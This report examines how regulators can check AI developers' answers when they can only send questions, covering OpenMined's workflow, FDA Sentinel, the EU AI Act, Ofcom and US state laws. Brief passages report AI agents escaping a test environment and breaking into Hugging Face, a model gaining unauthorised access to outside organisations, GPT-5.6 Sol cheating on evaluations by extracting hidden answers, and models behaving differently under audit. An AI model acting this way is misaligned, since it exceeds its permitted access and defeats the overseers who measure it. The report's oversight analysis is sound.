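# Checking AI developers' answers when regulators can only ask questions

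## How a regulator oversees a developer it can only question

In question-only oversight, a regulator sends questions to a company and receives results, but never holds the data behind them. In AI governance, the company is a developer, a firm that builds AI models and runs them for the public. The data are its record set, meaning the conversation logs, files or test results from which it computes an answer. The developer runs the regulator's question on its own machines and sends back the result, often a single number. Drug-safety officials and researchers who study social media already work this way, and several groups have proposed it for AI. The arrangement keeps private data where they are, but the regulator learns about the developer only what the developer tells it.

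### From question to answer

OpenMined, a nonprofit that writes free software for studying data without copying it, describes the workflow in *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else (part 1)*. The workflow has seven steps for an outside auditor and the owner of an AI model. Here, the regulator would be the auditor and the developer would be the owner.

The developer chooses a setup, starts a server inside its own systems and loads two versions of the record set. One is the real log, and the other is a mock table with the same size, columns and types of entry but invented values. The regulator can download only the mock table. It uses this table to write a short program that computes the answer it wants, since a program that runs on the mock table will also run on the real log. The developer reads the program, tries it out, and approves it, refuses it or asks for changes. After approval,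 the regulator downloads the result. A regulator without programmers could put its question in words and leave the coding to the developer's staff, but it would then give up control over how they count.

OpenMined's demonstration uses a small log of text from GPT-2, an early language model, and an auditor's program that measures how toxic the model's replies were. To approve the auditor's request, the log's owner runs the program on the real log, looks at the result, and deposits it on the server for the auditor to collect. Nothing in that step would stop the owner from depositing a different number, or from loading a doctored log at the start. OpenMined acknowledges that the simplest of its five setups requires the auditor to trust that the data are genuine, and that only the more elaborate ones add ways to verify the result.

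### Why developers keep the data to themselves

Beers and Toner (2025), in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, write that owners of AI systems are reluctant to give outsiders access because of concerns about user privacy, system security and the value of intellectual property. Evaluators also need to keep their test material secret. Some of these reasons are much stronger than others.

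User privacy is the strongest reason not to give a regulator conversation logs. The users are not part of the dispute between regulator and developer, the developer cannot waive their privacy for them, and nobody can undo a leak. Deleting names gives only limited protection when users have written about their health or their marriage.

Security is an equally strong reason to withhold access when the regulator wants to examine the model. A thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, has the model. Even partial access to a model's internals can let an evaluator work out its size and architecture, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). But a regulator doesn't need the weights to count conversations, so this reason doesn't justify withholding logs.

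The case for keeping test material secret is strong but narrow. A set of questions about biological weapons is sensitive in itself, and a developer that saw it could train its model to pass. Beers and Toner describe a trial in which the UK AI Safety Institute hid its test questions from the developer Anthropic, and Anthropic hid its model from the institute. The trial used public data as a stand-in for the secrets.

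Trade secrets look like the weakest reason for limiting access. Other industries let auditors in under confidentiality agreements, with temporary accounts and on-site reading rooms, and Charnock and colleagues think AI companies could do much the same. Companies can also easily label facts as trade secrets when they are merely embarrassing. While lobbying on the EU's AI law in 2021, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than direct access to its source code. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) call this claim unsubstantiated in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*.

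These are all reasons to keep raw data in place, but they are weak reasons to refuse to answer questions. Beers and Toner conclude that owners can no longer treat privacy, security and intellectual property as conclusive excuses. In the deployments they describe, however, the owner could reject any question, and only legislation would remove that veto.

### The Dailymotion pilot

In March 2019 a terrorist killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and streamed the attack on Facebook. Governments and internet companies responded with the Christchurch Call, a pledge to eliminate terrorist and violent extremist content online. One of its projects, launched in 2022, aimed to let independent researchers study the algorithms that recommend content. According to OpenMined's case study on the British government's website, the first phase ended in November 2023, after four outside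 researchers sent queries to LinkedIn and Dailymotion, a French video platform.

Dailymotion loaded a dataset onto a secure server. The dataset linked each video's title and tags to how heavily Dailymotion's algorithm recommended it. The company gave the researchers mock data. They proposed investigating whether the algorithm favoured sexually suggestive videos, and sent code with an explanation of exactly how they would do it. Dailymotion reviewed the proposal and let the code run. The researchers found that the algorithm did not disproportionately amplify highly suggestive content. OpenMined's *New Research Shows Promise for Safe, Secure & Private Auditing* reports that they also found that the top 10 per cent of Dailymotion's videos received 75 per cent of its recommendations, a more lopsided pattern than LinkedIn's.

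So the workflow can produce real findings, some of them not especially flattering, from data the researchers never saw. It did so with OpenMined's simplest setup, so the findings hold only if Dailymotion loaded a complete and genuine dataset. There is no sign that it did anything else, and a research pilot gave it fairly little reason to, but the researchers had no way to check. Beers and Toner leave it to future versions of the software to protect against an owner who deletes logs or swaps one model for another.

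### Sentinel, where the data holders have little at stake

Sentinel, the network the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses to watch for harm from drugs and devices already on sale, has run on the same principle for years at a much larger scale. Abbott's *The Sentinel Initiative as a Knowledge Commons* traces it to the withdrawal of the painkiller Vioxx in 2004 and to a 2007 law that told the FDA to build a surveillance system. The law gave the agency no money for this and did not require anyone to share data, so the FDA had to persuade insurers and health-care providers to join. Many would not have handed over their records, and a researcher at the health system Kaiser Permanente told Abbott that a central database would have been a nonstarter. By the mid-2010s, about 18 of these "data partners" let the FDA query records on more than 178 million people.

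The Sentinel Coordinating Center (2016) breaks a query into six steps. A user writes the query as a computer program and submits it. The data partners retrieve the program, review it and run it on their own data, review the results, and return them over a secure network to the centre, which adds them up. All partners keep their records in the same format, so the same program works for all of them. Under the Sentinel Initiative's *Principles & Policies*, partners normally send totals, and send person-level information only when a query needs it. Abbott notes that on rare occasions the FDA has to see a patient's actual record to confirm that a drug did harm.

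Sentinel also checks the quality of its data before using them. Sentinel Initiative's *How Sentinel Works* describes a program that looks for missing values and tables that contradict each other. Staff at the operations centre then compare the new data with the previous batch. These checks are good at catching mistakes but would be poor at catching a determined liar, because the partner runs the program and reports its output.

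That is acceptable for Sentinel because its partners gain almost nothing by lying. They are asked about somebody else's drug, the FDA pays them roughly what participation costs, and it usually does not learn which partner supplied which figures. The FDA also won their honest cooperation partly by agreeing to keep Sentinel to questions of safety, which ruled out the questions that would have tested that cooperation. Partners had worried about exposing their own weaknesses, such as a hospital's high complication rate, and some opposed any move into comparing how well treatments work. Richard Platt, who led the system, told Abbott that it depended on trust that the work would not be "to the disadvantage of parties".

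An AI regulator cannot make that bargain. Its questions concern the developer's own product, and the developer may lose money, customers or permission to operate if it gives a bad answer. The regulator also cannot compare one partner's figures with those of seventeen others, since only one company holds the log. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes how such an inquiry can go. After autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, three researchers carried out the only outside investigation. They had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact anything non-public from their report.

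### A worked question

An invented example helps to compare methods for checking answers. A developer's model handled 100 million conversations last quarter. The developer's monitoring software flagged 2,000 of them because the user seemed to want help with a biological weapon. The regulator asks in how many of those 2,000 the model gave substantive help. The developer answers 10, but the true number is 40.

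The developer has reported a failure rate of 0.5 per cent among flagged conversations when the real rate is 2 per cent, leaving out 30 conversations in which its model helped. A count of 10 looks as plausible to the regulator as a count of 40, because the developer made up the mock data and they contain no hint of the real total. The regulator receives the same number whether the developer lied or counted carelessly.

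### What a truthful answer would leave out

Even if the developer had answered 40, the regulator would still lack a good deal of information. Casper and colleagues explained why in 2024 for the similar case of black-box access, in which an auditor can send inputs to a system and study the outputs but cannot look inside. White-box access adds the weights, the intermediate values that the model computes while producing a reply, and the ability to retrain it. Outside-the-box access, as they call it, covers code, training data, documents and the developer's internal test results. A regulator that can only ask questions can ask about logs, which a black-box auditor never sees, but it cannot watch the model reply as the auditor does.

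Several of their points still apply. An AI system has so many possible inputs that auditors have to guess which ones matter, and they miss failures that the usual tests do not provoke. In the worked question, the count covers only conversations that the monitoring software flagged, so one in which the user disguised the request well enough appears in neither the 2,000 nor the 40. Black-box auditors also cannot separate a model's behavior from the effect of the filters around it. The regulator would likewise not know whether the model refused in the other 1,960 conversations or a filter caught its reply, which matters if someone later finds a way round the filter. A log of past use also cannot show what a model would do after further training, and training on a small number of harmful examples can remove most of its safeguards. More questions would close some of these gaps, if the regulator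 thought to ask them.

Later work has mostly agreed with Casper and colleagues about the problem and found that practice has been slow to change. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues wrote that developers still often restricted outside evaluators to black-box access, and that two evaluators had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites deeper access in government testing and some pilots, but describes outside access as still at the developer's discretion.

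Goyal and colleagues tested experimentally how much access helps an auditor and found that it depends on the task. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors, varying each auditor's size, the number of queries it could make and how much of the model it could see. When the task was to estimate how differently a classifier treated two groups, access to the model's internals barely helped because the outputs already contained the information. More queries helped much more. Internal access was more useful when the simulated developer cheated by reporting the model's response to a different input, chosen to look plausible. Auditors that saw only the final yes-or-no output scored about 0.50 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, however many queries they made. Access to the model's internals raised the average score by about 0.2.

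The classifiers in that experiment had only five input features each, so the figures are weak evidence about a chatbot, but the contrast fits the worked question fairly well. The regulator wants a count, and it hardly needs to see inside the model to get one. But it has no grounds for believing that the developer ran the agreed program on the whole, real log and passed on the result unchanged.

### Hashes and digital signatures

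Most technical methods for supplying that ground rely on two standard tools from cryptography. The first is a hash, a string of fixed length, commonly 256 bits, that a public formula computes from a file of any size. The same file always gives the same hash, but if someone deletes one conversation from a log of 100 million, or alters a single letter, the hash changes completely. With a well-designed formula, nobody can in practice find two different files that share a hash. A regulator that holds only the hash of a log can therefore check later whether a file the developer produces is the same log. The hash does not show whether the log was complete when the hash was computed.

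A digital signature ties a message to its sender. The signer has a pair of matching keys, keeps one secret and publishes the other. The signer uses the secret key to compute a signature from the message, or more often from its hash, and anyone can check the signature with the public key. The check fails if the message has changed or if the signer used a different key. If the developer signs its answer of 10, the regulator can prove to a court years later which number it received and from whom. The check doesn't show whether the answer is true, since a signed answer of 40 would pass it too.

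## What the law lets regulators ask, and what it does about false answers

A signed answer helps a court only if a law punishes false answers. Such laws differ in what a regulator may ask, whether it may also examine the system, the penalty for a false or incomplete answer, and whether anyone has used the power. The European Union has the widest powers over AI developers and began to use them in August 2026. Britain's Online Safety Act, written mainly for social media, comes closest to giving a regulator the right to look at a system without taking its data. American state laws mostly list what developers must report and give officials little help in asking about anything else.

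### Questions under the EU AI Act

The AI Act regulates "providers of general-purpose AI models", meaning developers of models that can do many different tasks. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these rules through its AI Office. *Article 91* lets the Commission demand the documents that developers have to keep, and "any additional information that is necessary for the purpose of assessing compliance". In each request, the Commission must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information it wants, set a deadline and mention the fines for a bad answer. The developer must reply, and it remains responsible for the answer even if its lawyers send it.

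The worked question would probably qualify. Developers of the most advanced models have to assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, and the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists biological incidents among those harms. A count of conversations in which a model helped with a biological weapon is evidence of how well the developer has assessed and reduced that risk. But Article 91 covers requests for information and does not mention running a regulator's program. The Commission could describe in its request how it wants the conversations counted, but it would have to trust that the developer's staff had counted them that way.

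Under Article 113 of the *EU AI Act*, developers' duties began in August 2025, while the powers to question, evaluate and fine them began on 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed other parts of the Act in 2026 but did not change the articles on questions, evaluations and fines. The Commission's edition marks every passage that the Omnibus changed, and these three articles have no such marks.

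The CADE Project's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* reports that the Omnibus did add a power of on-site inspection, but it covers AI systems, not the models they run on. A chatbot can count as such a system when one company makes both the chatbot and its model. The rules that the AI Office now enforces for such chatbots are mostly bans on harmful practices and duties to tell users that they are dealing with AI, so the inspection power would not fit the worked question well.

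### From the answer to the model

The European Commission's *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it when the answers to its questions are insufficient for judging compliance, or when it is investigating a large-scale risk. The Commission can then require access to the model through an API (the interface other software uses to send requests to a model) or other technical means, including source code.

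The European Commission added detailed rules in July 2026, in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*. They took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The rules let the Commission ask for the model's weights, access to the machines that host it, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while an evaluator interacts with it. This access can match what the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging of the evaluators' activity, to the extent that this protects the evaluation. This helps keep the test questions secret from the developer.

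On paper, the EU can do more than ask questions, but it would still have trouble with the worked question. An answer of 10 that arrives on time, looks complete and is plausible gives the Commission no reason to call its information insufficient. The Commission could rely on the other ground and investigate the risk directly, but it would get access only to the model. Evaluators could send the model their own requests for help with a biological weapon and see how often it complied. If it complied far more often than the reported 0.5 per cent, they would have grounds for suspicion but not proof, because their requests would differ from those of real users.

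Someone has to go back to the 2,000 conversations to prove that the answer of 10 was false. The Commission might argue that employee-level access, or access to the hosting machines, includes the conversation log. A developer could reply that a record of what users wrote is not part of a model. The rules do not mention conversation logs, and they are too new for the courts to have settled the question.

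### What a false answer costs in the EU

The European Commission's *Article 101* sets a maximum fine of 3 per cent of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers can be fined for failing to comply with a request or for supplying "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information". The maximum is €15 million for developers with a turnover below €500 million, and would be €300 million for one with a turnover of €10 billion.

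The Commission can fine a developer that acted "intentionally or negligently". For a miscounted log, it would only have to show that the developer counted carelessly, not that anyone meant to hide the missing 30 conversations. The wording also covers an answer that is accurate but incomplete.

Before fining a developer, the Commission has to send it the preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The July rules give the Commission five years from the misconduct to impose a fine. Each new request for information restarts the five-year period, but the total cannot exceed ten years, not counting time spent in court. The Commission can reopen a closed case if it later learns that it relied on false information. Documents sent to the Commission in these proceedings need a qualified electronic signature, which is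 a digital signature tied to a certified identity.

All this applies once the Commission knows that an answer was false. The AI Office's best chance of finding out may be the whistleblower tool it launched alongside its new powers. The tool lets a developer's staff report violations in confidence, which could help because somebody in the company would have seen the number 40 or would know that nobody had looked properly.

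### The first European requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers before the Office. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen told Euractiv what the requests covered (*EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). The Commission asked some developers of the most advanced models how they prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model's use after release. It also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright law.

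These are mostly questions about practices, which a developer can answer with a description. A description is harder to prove false than a number. "We review flagged conversations promptly" may be neither clearly true nor clearly false, but a reported count of 10 is wrong if the log contains 40.

Mätzler notes that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". In EU competition law, a company may decline to answer a simple request but faces a fine if it answers falsely. Article 101, by contrast, allows a fine in either case. Euractiv reports, however, that the Commission would follow an unanswered request with another one before fining anyone. If that is how the Office proceeds, a developer would run less risk by ignoring the first letter than by replying with a false count.

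OpenAI and Anthropic soon received requests about particular events. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that both companies had handed over documents voluntarily and that the AI Office found them insufficient. The Office then used its formal power. Lawyers quickly disputed whether it could, because they read the Act's research exemption as covering tests. If they are right, the Commission can ask about a model's public use but may have no right to ask about laboratory tests, where some of the worst behaviour first appears.

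Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission went back to both companies in November to ask how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. Uuk also describes an open letter to EU leaders from three civil-society groups, supported by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The groups object that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what developers declare about themselves. They ask the EU to build the capacity to check such claims, for instance about evaluation results and the amount of computing power used. This does seem to be the weak point, because the Commission already has broad legal powers and can demand a count of incidents, but cannot easily verify it.

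The AI Office may be moving towards closer contact with developers. In its *Call for participants*, the European Commission seeks expert advice on embedded evaluations, in which evaluators work inside the company.

### Watching a test under Britain's Online Safety Act

Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, enforces the Online Safety Act of 2023. Under section 100, it can send a company an information notice requiring anything it needs for its online safety work. The company may have to produce information that does not yet exist, for example by running a test and reporting the result. The Act as passed covers services where users share content with each other, search services and pornography sites. It therefore covers some AI products, but a chatbot that only talks to its user can fall outside it.

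Section 100 also lets Ofcom require a company to provide remote access so that Ofcom can view, "in real time", how the company's systems and algorithms operate, or the results of a test as the company performs it. The data stay on the company's machines. The company gets at least seven days' notice.

For the worked question, a regulator with this power could agree on a counting program with the developer, connect to the developer's system, and watch the staff run the program on the log. The regulator would see the result, 40, without needing to read any conversation, and the developer could no longer write 10 in its reply.

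This solves only part of the problem. Ofcom would see a program run on a file that the company says is its conversation log, and a week is long enough to prepare a shorter one. A remote viewer also cannot easily tell whether the program on the screen is the agreed one or a lookalike that prints whatever number its author chose. However, a company would have to plan such a deception and involve several employees, which is much riskier than typing a wrong figure into a letter.

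Ofcom also has stronger powers. It can order a report from an outside expert at the company's expense, interview staff, and send inspectors to the premises under an audit notice. So the British model lets a regulator start with a question, watch a test if the answer looks doubtful, and visit the company if the test also looks doubtful.

Under the Act, Ofcom can fine a company that breaches its duty to give accurate information up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. It is also a crime to knowingly or recklessly give Ofcom information that is "false in a material respect", or to destroy or alter information that Ofcom has demanded. The most serious of these offences carry up to two years in prison. The EU's fines apply only to the company, but Ofcom can require a company to name a senior manager who will answer for its reply. That manager can be personally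 liable for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent an offence.

Ofcom issued its first fine under the Act in October 2025, against the message board 4chan, which had ignored requests for its assessment of illegal content and for its revenue. The fine was £20,000 plus a daily amount. Ofcom has also fined companies for wrong answers under an older British law on video-sharing sites, which also required accurate answers. TikTok paid £1.875 million in 2024 for giving Ofcom wrong figures on the use of its parental controls. The company behind OnlyFans, a subscription site known for pornography, paid £1.05 million in 2025. It had told Ofcom that its age-checking software challenged anybody who appeared to be under 23, when the real setting was 20.

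The OnlyFans case closely resembles the worked question because the false number was plausible. Ofcom learned of both errors because the companies reported them. That reflects well on the companies and perhaps on the law, since the risk of a heavier penalty gives a company a reason to correct itself. The fines therefore show how Ofcom treats errors that companies report, but they are no evidence that it can detect concealed ones.

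### Reports and audits in three American states

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies mainly on compulsory reports. Its heaviest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risk, and a report on each new frontier model when they release it. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days.

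These reports don't cover the worked question. The law's list of incidents includes harm from a catastrophic risk, a loss of control that injures someone and a few other cases, but probably not a conversation in which a model gave dangerous help with no known result. SB 53 itself gives no official the power to ask for the number, although the state's attorney general can use general law to investigate suspected violations.

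If a developer did volunteer a figure, it would be subject to SB 53, which forbids a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from a developer's models or how it manages that risk. The law exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, so an honest miscount might not break it, though Article 101 would cover the same mistake. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer. For the company with a turnover of €10 billion, that is less than one per cent of the European maximum.

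Developers may also black out trade secrets and security-sensitive details in what they publish. They must describe what they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. Keeping the full version is useful because an investigator can later compare it with the published text.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the thinking behind SB 53. The law relies on companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, because the companies have much of the expertise. Government bodies are then supposed to verify the companies' claims. The report calls the law "a critical first step" and recommends that California strengthen its system of outside evaluation and make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. The text of the law supports the case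 for stronger verification, because its disclosure provisions are detailed while verification depends largely on whistleblowers, whom it protects, and on the attorney general noticing that something is wrong.

California has since begun to fill this gap. In 2026 its legislature passed SB 813, which has a state agency convene groups to write standards for outside verifiers, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering audits. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes both laws, along with a Virginia law that orders a study of licensing. The California laws set rules for auditors but don't require developers to hire one.

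New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It resembles California's law but sets a shorter deadline, 72 hours, for reporting critical incidents. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) puts the maximum fine for a first violation at $1 million. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law in December 2025, her office announced that later violations could bring fines of up to $3 million, and that the attorney general could sue developers that make false statements or fail to file reports. The law also creates an oversight office within the state's Department of Financial Services.

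Illinois's SB 315, which also starts in 2027, goes further by requiring large developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. Morrison Foerster (2026), in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, calls it the first state law to require one. According to the Transparency Coalition, the law also sets rules for the auditor's access and for keeping and publishing the results. An auditor with access to internal systems might be able to count the conversations in the log, which the California and New York laws don't let officials do. But the yearly audit checks whether the developer follows its own safety framework and the law, so an auditor would recount the 2,000 conversations only if that fell within the audit's scope.

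### The White House accord

The main federal instrument is a voluntary accord that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed with the White House in September 2026. It set out four commitments without dates, which were added in December, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim for an independent board committee to meet to review compliance.

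Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline to finish. A company can therefore meet the December date by signing a contract. The accord may still matter, because it could put an outside auditor into six large companies a year before Illinois requires one. But it carries no fine if a company gives its auditor a false count or hires nobody. The government would have to find some other law that the company had broken, such as one against fraud.

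### The regimes side by side

| Regime | What officials may ask | Access beyond the answer | Cost of a false or incomplete answer | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Required documents and anything else needed to judge compliance | Evaluation of the model, with access up to employee level; access to conversation logs is unsettled | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; negligence is enough | Requests to developers since August 2026, including OpenAI and Anthropic |
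| UK Online Safety Act | Anything needed for Ofcom's online safety work, including new tests | Live remote viewing of systems and tests; expert reports; inspection of premises | Up to 10% of worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater; prison for some offences | 4chan fined for not answering; TikTok and OnlyFans fined for wrong answers under an older law |
| California SB 53 | No new power to ask; developers file set reports | None under the law itself | Up to $1 million per violation, with a good-faith exception | Reporting duties in force since January 2026 |
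| New York RAISE Act | Set reports, with critical incidents due within 72 hours | No yearly audit | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations | Starts January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Set reports, including summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments | Independent audit every year from 2028 | The yearly audit may expose it | Starts January 2027 |
| White House accord | Nothing that a company must answer | External auditor, hired by the company | No penalty under the accord | Auditors due by 31 December 2026 |

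## The ways an answer can be wrong

Penalties for false answers apply only after someone has shown that an answer was false. An answer can go wrong at several points between the log and the regulator, and a regulator can rely on it only if five conditions hold. If any one of them fails in the worked question, the regulator can receive an answer of 10 when the true count is 40.

1. **The record set is complete and genuine.** Before running the program, the developer deletes 30 of the 40 conversations, or loses them in a storage fault. A regulator that knew there were 2,000 flagged conversations might notice a log of 1,970, so a careful cheat would keep the conversations and rewrite the model's replies as refusals.
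2. **The records concern the right model, version and period.** The developer updated its model halfway through the quarter, and the old version gave 30 of the 40 helpful replies. The developer searches only the new version's log.
3. **The computation was the one the regulator asked for.** The agreed program reads every reply in a conversation. The developer's staff run one that reads only the first reply, and in 30 conversations the model refused at first and helped later.
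4. **The developer passed on the result unaltered.** The program prints 40, and somebody writes 10 in the letter.
5. **The question measures what the regulator wants to know.** The regulator cares about any help that would bring a user closer to a weapon, but it never defined "substantive help". The developer counts only replies with complete instructions, and there are 10 of those.

Checking one condition does not show that the others hold. Ofcom can watch the agreed program run, for example, but this would not reveal that 30 conversations had vanished from the log the week before.

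Getting the model version right can be hard because several variants can exist at once. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, reports that OpenAI supplied both the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version for an evaluation in June 2026. A count from one variant may not hold for another, and outsiders have only limited ways to test which model a company is serving. AI systems can also behave differently under audit than in ordinary use, so even a genuine test record may not show how the system behaved for users.

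### Loose questions

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much an answer can depend on a definition. METR wanted to know the model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time, with length measured by how long a skilled person needs. The model often cheated. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

When METR counted cheating as failure, which is its usual rule, it estimated a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. When it excluded the attempts that involved cheating, the estimate was 71 hours, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours. When it counted them as successes, the estimate was more than 270 hours. METR published all three figures and considered none of them robust. A developer that had to give a regulator "the time horizon" could choose any of the three and defend its choice. Results can also depend on the test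 set-up. OpenAI gives the example of its model GPT-5.5 in simulated cyberattacks, where the choice of harness, the software that runs the model during a test, materially changed the result.

Social media companies have more experience answering loosely defined questions. The EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to publish figures on their users and moderation, and in July 2025 the European Commission introduced standard templates for these reports. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, examined the first standardised reports from eight platforms. YouTube reported 47 million monthly "active recipients" in the Netherlands, which has about 18 million residents. Google, its owner, complained that the Commission had given no precise guidance on how to count them.

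YouTube had no obvious reason to want that number, but other readings were more convenient. Most of the platforms reported taking no action on their own initiative against content because it was illegal. Several file such content under breaches of their own terms of service. An official who asked how much illegal content these companies had found for themselves would be told zero by most of them. Snapchat also files its actions this way, but it marked 28.9 per cent of them as involving illegal content too, so the platforms that reported zero probably left out a good deal of illegal content.

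A ratio can mislead even when everyone agrees on its definition. YouTube reported that its automated moderation of users' content was 98.9 per cent accurate, but that its recall, the share of offending items it caught, was 0.15 per cent. Both figures can be true if nearly all content is harmless, because a system that leaves almost everything alone will nearly always be right. The developer in the worked question could likewise truthfully report that its model avoided giving substantive help in a flagged conversation 99.99996 per cent of the time, by counting the 40 cases where it did give such help as a share of all 100 million conversations.

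*Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) attributes such problems partly to self-reporting, which lets companies choose what to disclose, and partly to reporting tools that accept minimal or vague details. A regulator can fix much of this on its own by defining its terms, asking for the raw counts behind every percentage, and writing the question as a program if the developer is willing to run it.

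### Structured transparency

The other four conditions depend on the developer. Two concern the data that go into the computation, and two concern what happens to those data afterwards. Trask, Bluemke and colleagues (2020) make a similar distinction in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency*. They define "structured transparency" as arrangements that control who can learn what, when they can learn it and what they can do with it. They divide the problem into five parts and illustrate each with the example of sending a letter.

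| Part | In a letter | In the worked question |
|---|---|---|
| Input privacy | The envelope, which stops the postal service from reading the contents | The regulator gets a count without reading any conversation |
| Output privacy | The writer leaves out sensitive details | Nobody can work out from the count what any one user wrote |
| Input verification | The signature | The log is the developer's real and complete log for the right model and quarter |
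| Output verification | A wax seal, which would break if somebody opened the letter | The agreed program produced the number, and nobody changed it |
| Flow governance | A safe with a combination that only the recipient knows | Both sides know who can approve, change or refuse a question |

The scheme does not cover whether the regulator asked a good question. Trask and colleagues address how to enforce a flow of information and leave others to decide which flow is desirable.

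The Dailymotion pilot was strong on privacy but weak on verification, which shows why it is useful to consider the two separately. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (2023), which applies the scheme to AI, warns that privacy on its own can conflict with the recipient's need to verify what it receives.

Not every arrangement needs verification. Trask and colleagues think an energy company that learns from household smart meters could probably do without it, because nobody involved has a reason to falsify anything. Sentinel's data partners are in roughly the same position, but an AI developer does have a reason to falsify its answers.

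### Why inputs are harder to verify

Checking the computation is easier than checking that the log is complete. The same program run on the same data gives the same result, so anyone who can repeat the run, or check a mathematical proof of it, can tell whether the number was computed correctly. But whether the log is complete depends on which conversations users actually had, and that can't be calculated from the file. Someone could delete a conversation and renumber the rest without leaving a gap.

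Trask and colleagues call the technical tools for input verification perhaps the most promising and least used of all. But their examples rely on someone other than the interested party. A driving licence is good evidence of a driver's age because the government issued it. In a verifiable election, voters can confirm that the final tally includes their votes. The developer, by contrast, writes the log, stores it and vouches for it. Its users could in principle check that their conversations are in the log, but the 40 who got help with a biological weapon are unlikely to come forward.

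Technical methods can partly verify a developer's log. A cryptographic commitment can show that the log hasn't changed since a certain date, and remote attestation can show which software a machine had loaded when it wrote the log. Neither would reveal a conversation that the developer routed to a different machine and never logged.

Even skilled outside evaluators sometimes rely on what the developer tells them. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" made METR more confident that its own test results for GPT-5 were not misleading. This is reasonable between organisations that cooperate voluntarily, but it uses one set of the developer's answers to support another.

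### The missing half of Facebook's American users

Facebook's work with Social Science One, a project that gives academics access to company data, is a well-documented case of problems with inputs. Social Science One's founders, Gary King and Nathaniel Persily, expected the first large data release to take two months, but it took twenty. The release came in February 2020 (Axios, *Facebook finally gives researchers access to promised data*, 2020).

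*Unprecedented Facebook URLs Dataset now Available for Academic Research*, by King and Persily, describes a dataset of more than 10 trillion numbers about 38 million web links, each shared publicly on Facebook more than 100 times. The numbers summarise what kinds of people viewed, shared or reacted to each link. Facebook kept the raw records, citing European privacy law and its settlement with an American regulator, and added random noise to the released figures. King and Persily disagreed with Facebook's view of the law but still expected that using the data would in most situations be "statistically equivalent to having a large sample".

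The sample was badly skewed. Facebook scored American users' "political page affinity" from -2 (most liberal) to 2 (most conservative), based on the pages they followed. About half had no score because they had not engaged enough with political pages, and the dataset left out all their activity. Facebook blamed a "technical error" and said that its figures for other countries appeared to be sound, according to Engadget's *Facebook has been giving misinformation researchers incomplete data*. The dataset's documentation, *Facebook Privacy-Protected Full URLs Data Set* (Messing, DeGregorio and colleagues, 2020), lists the political breakdown for the United States only. So some step in preparing the American data most likely dropped every user without a score.

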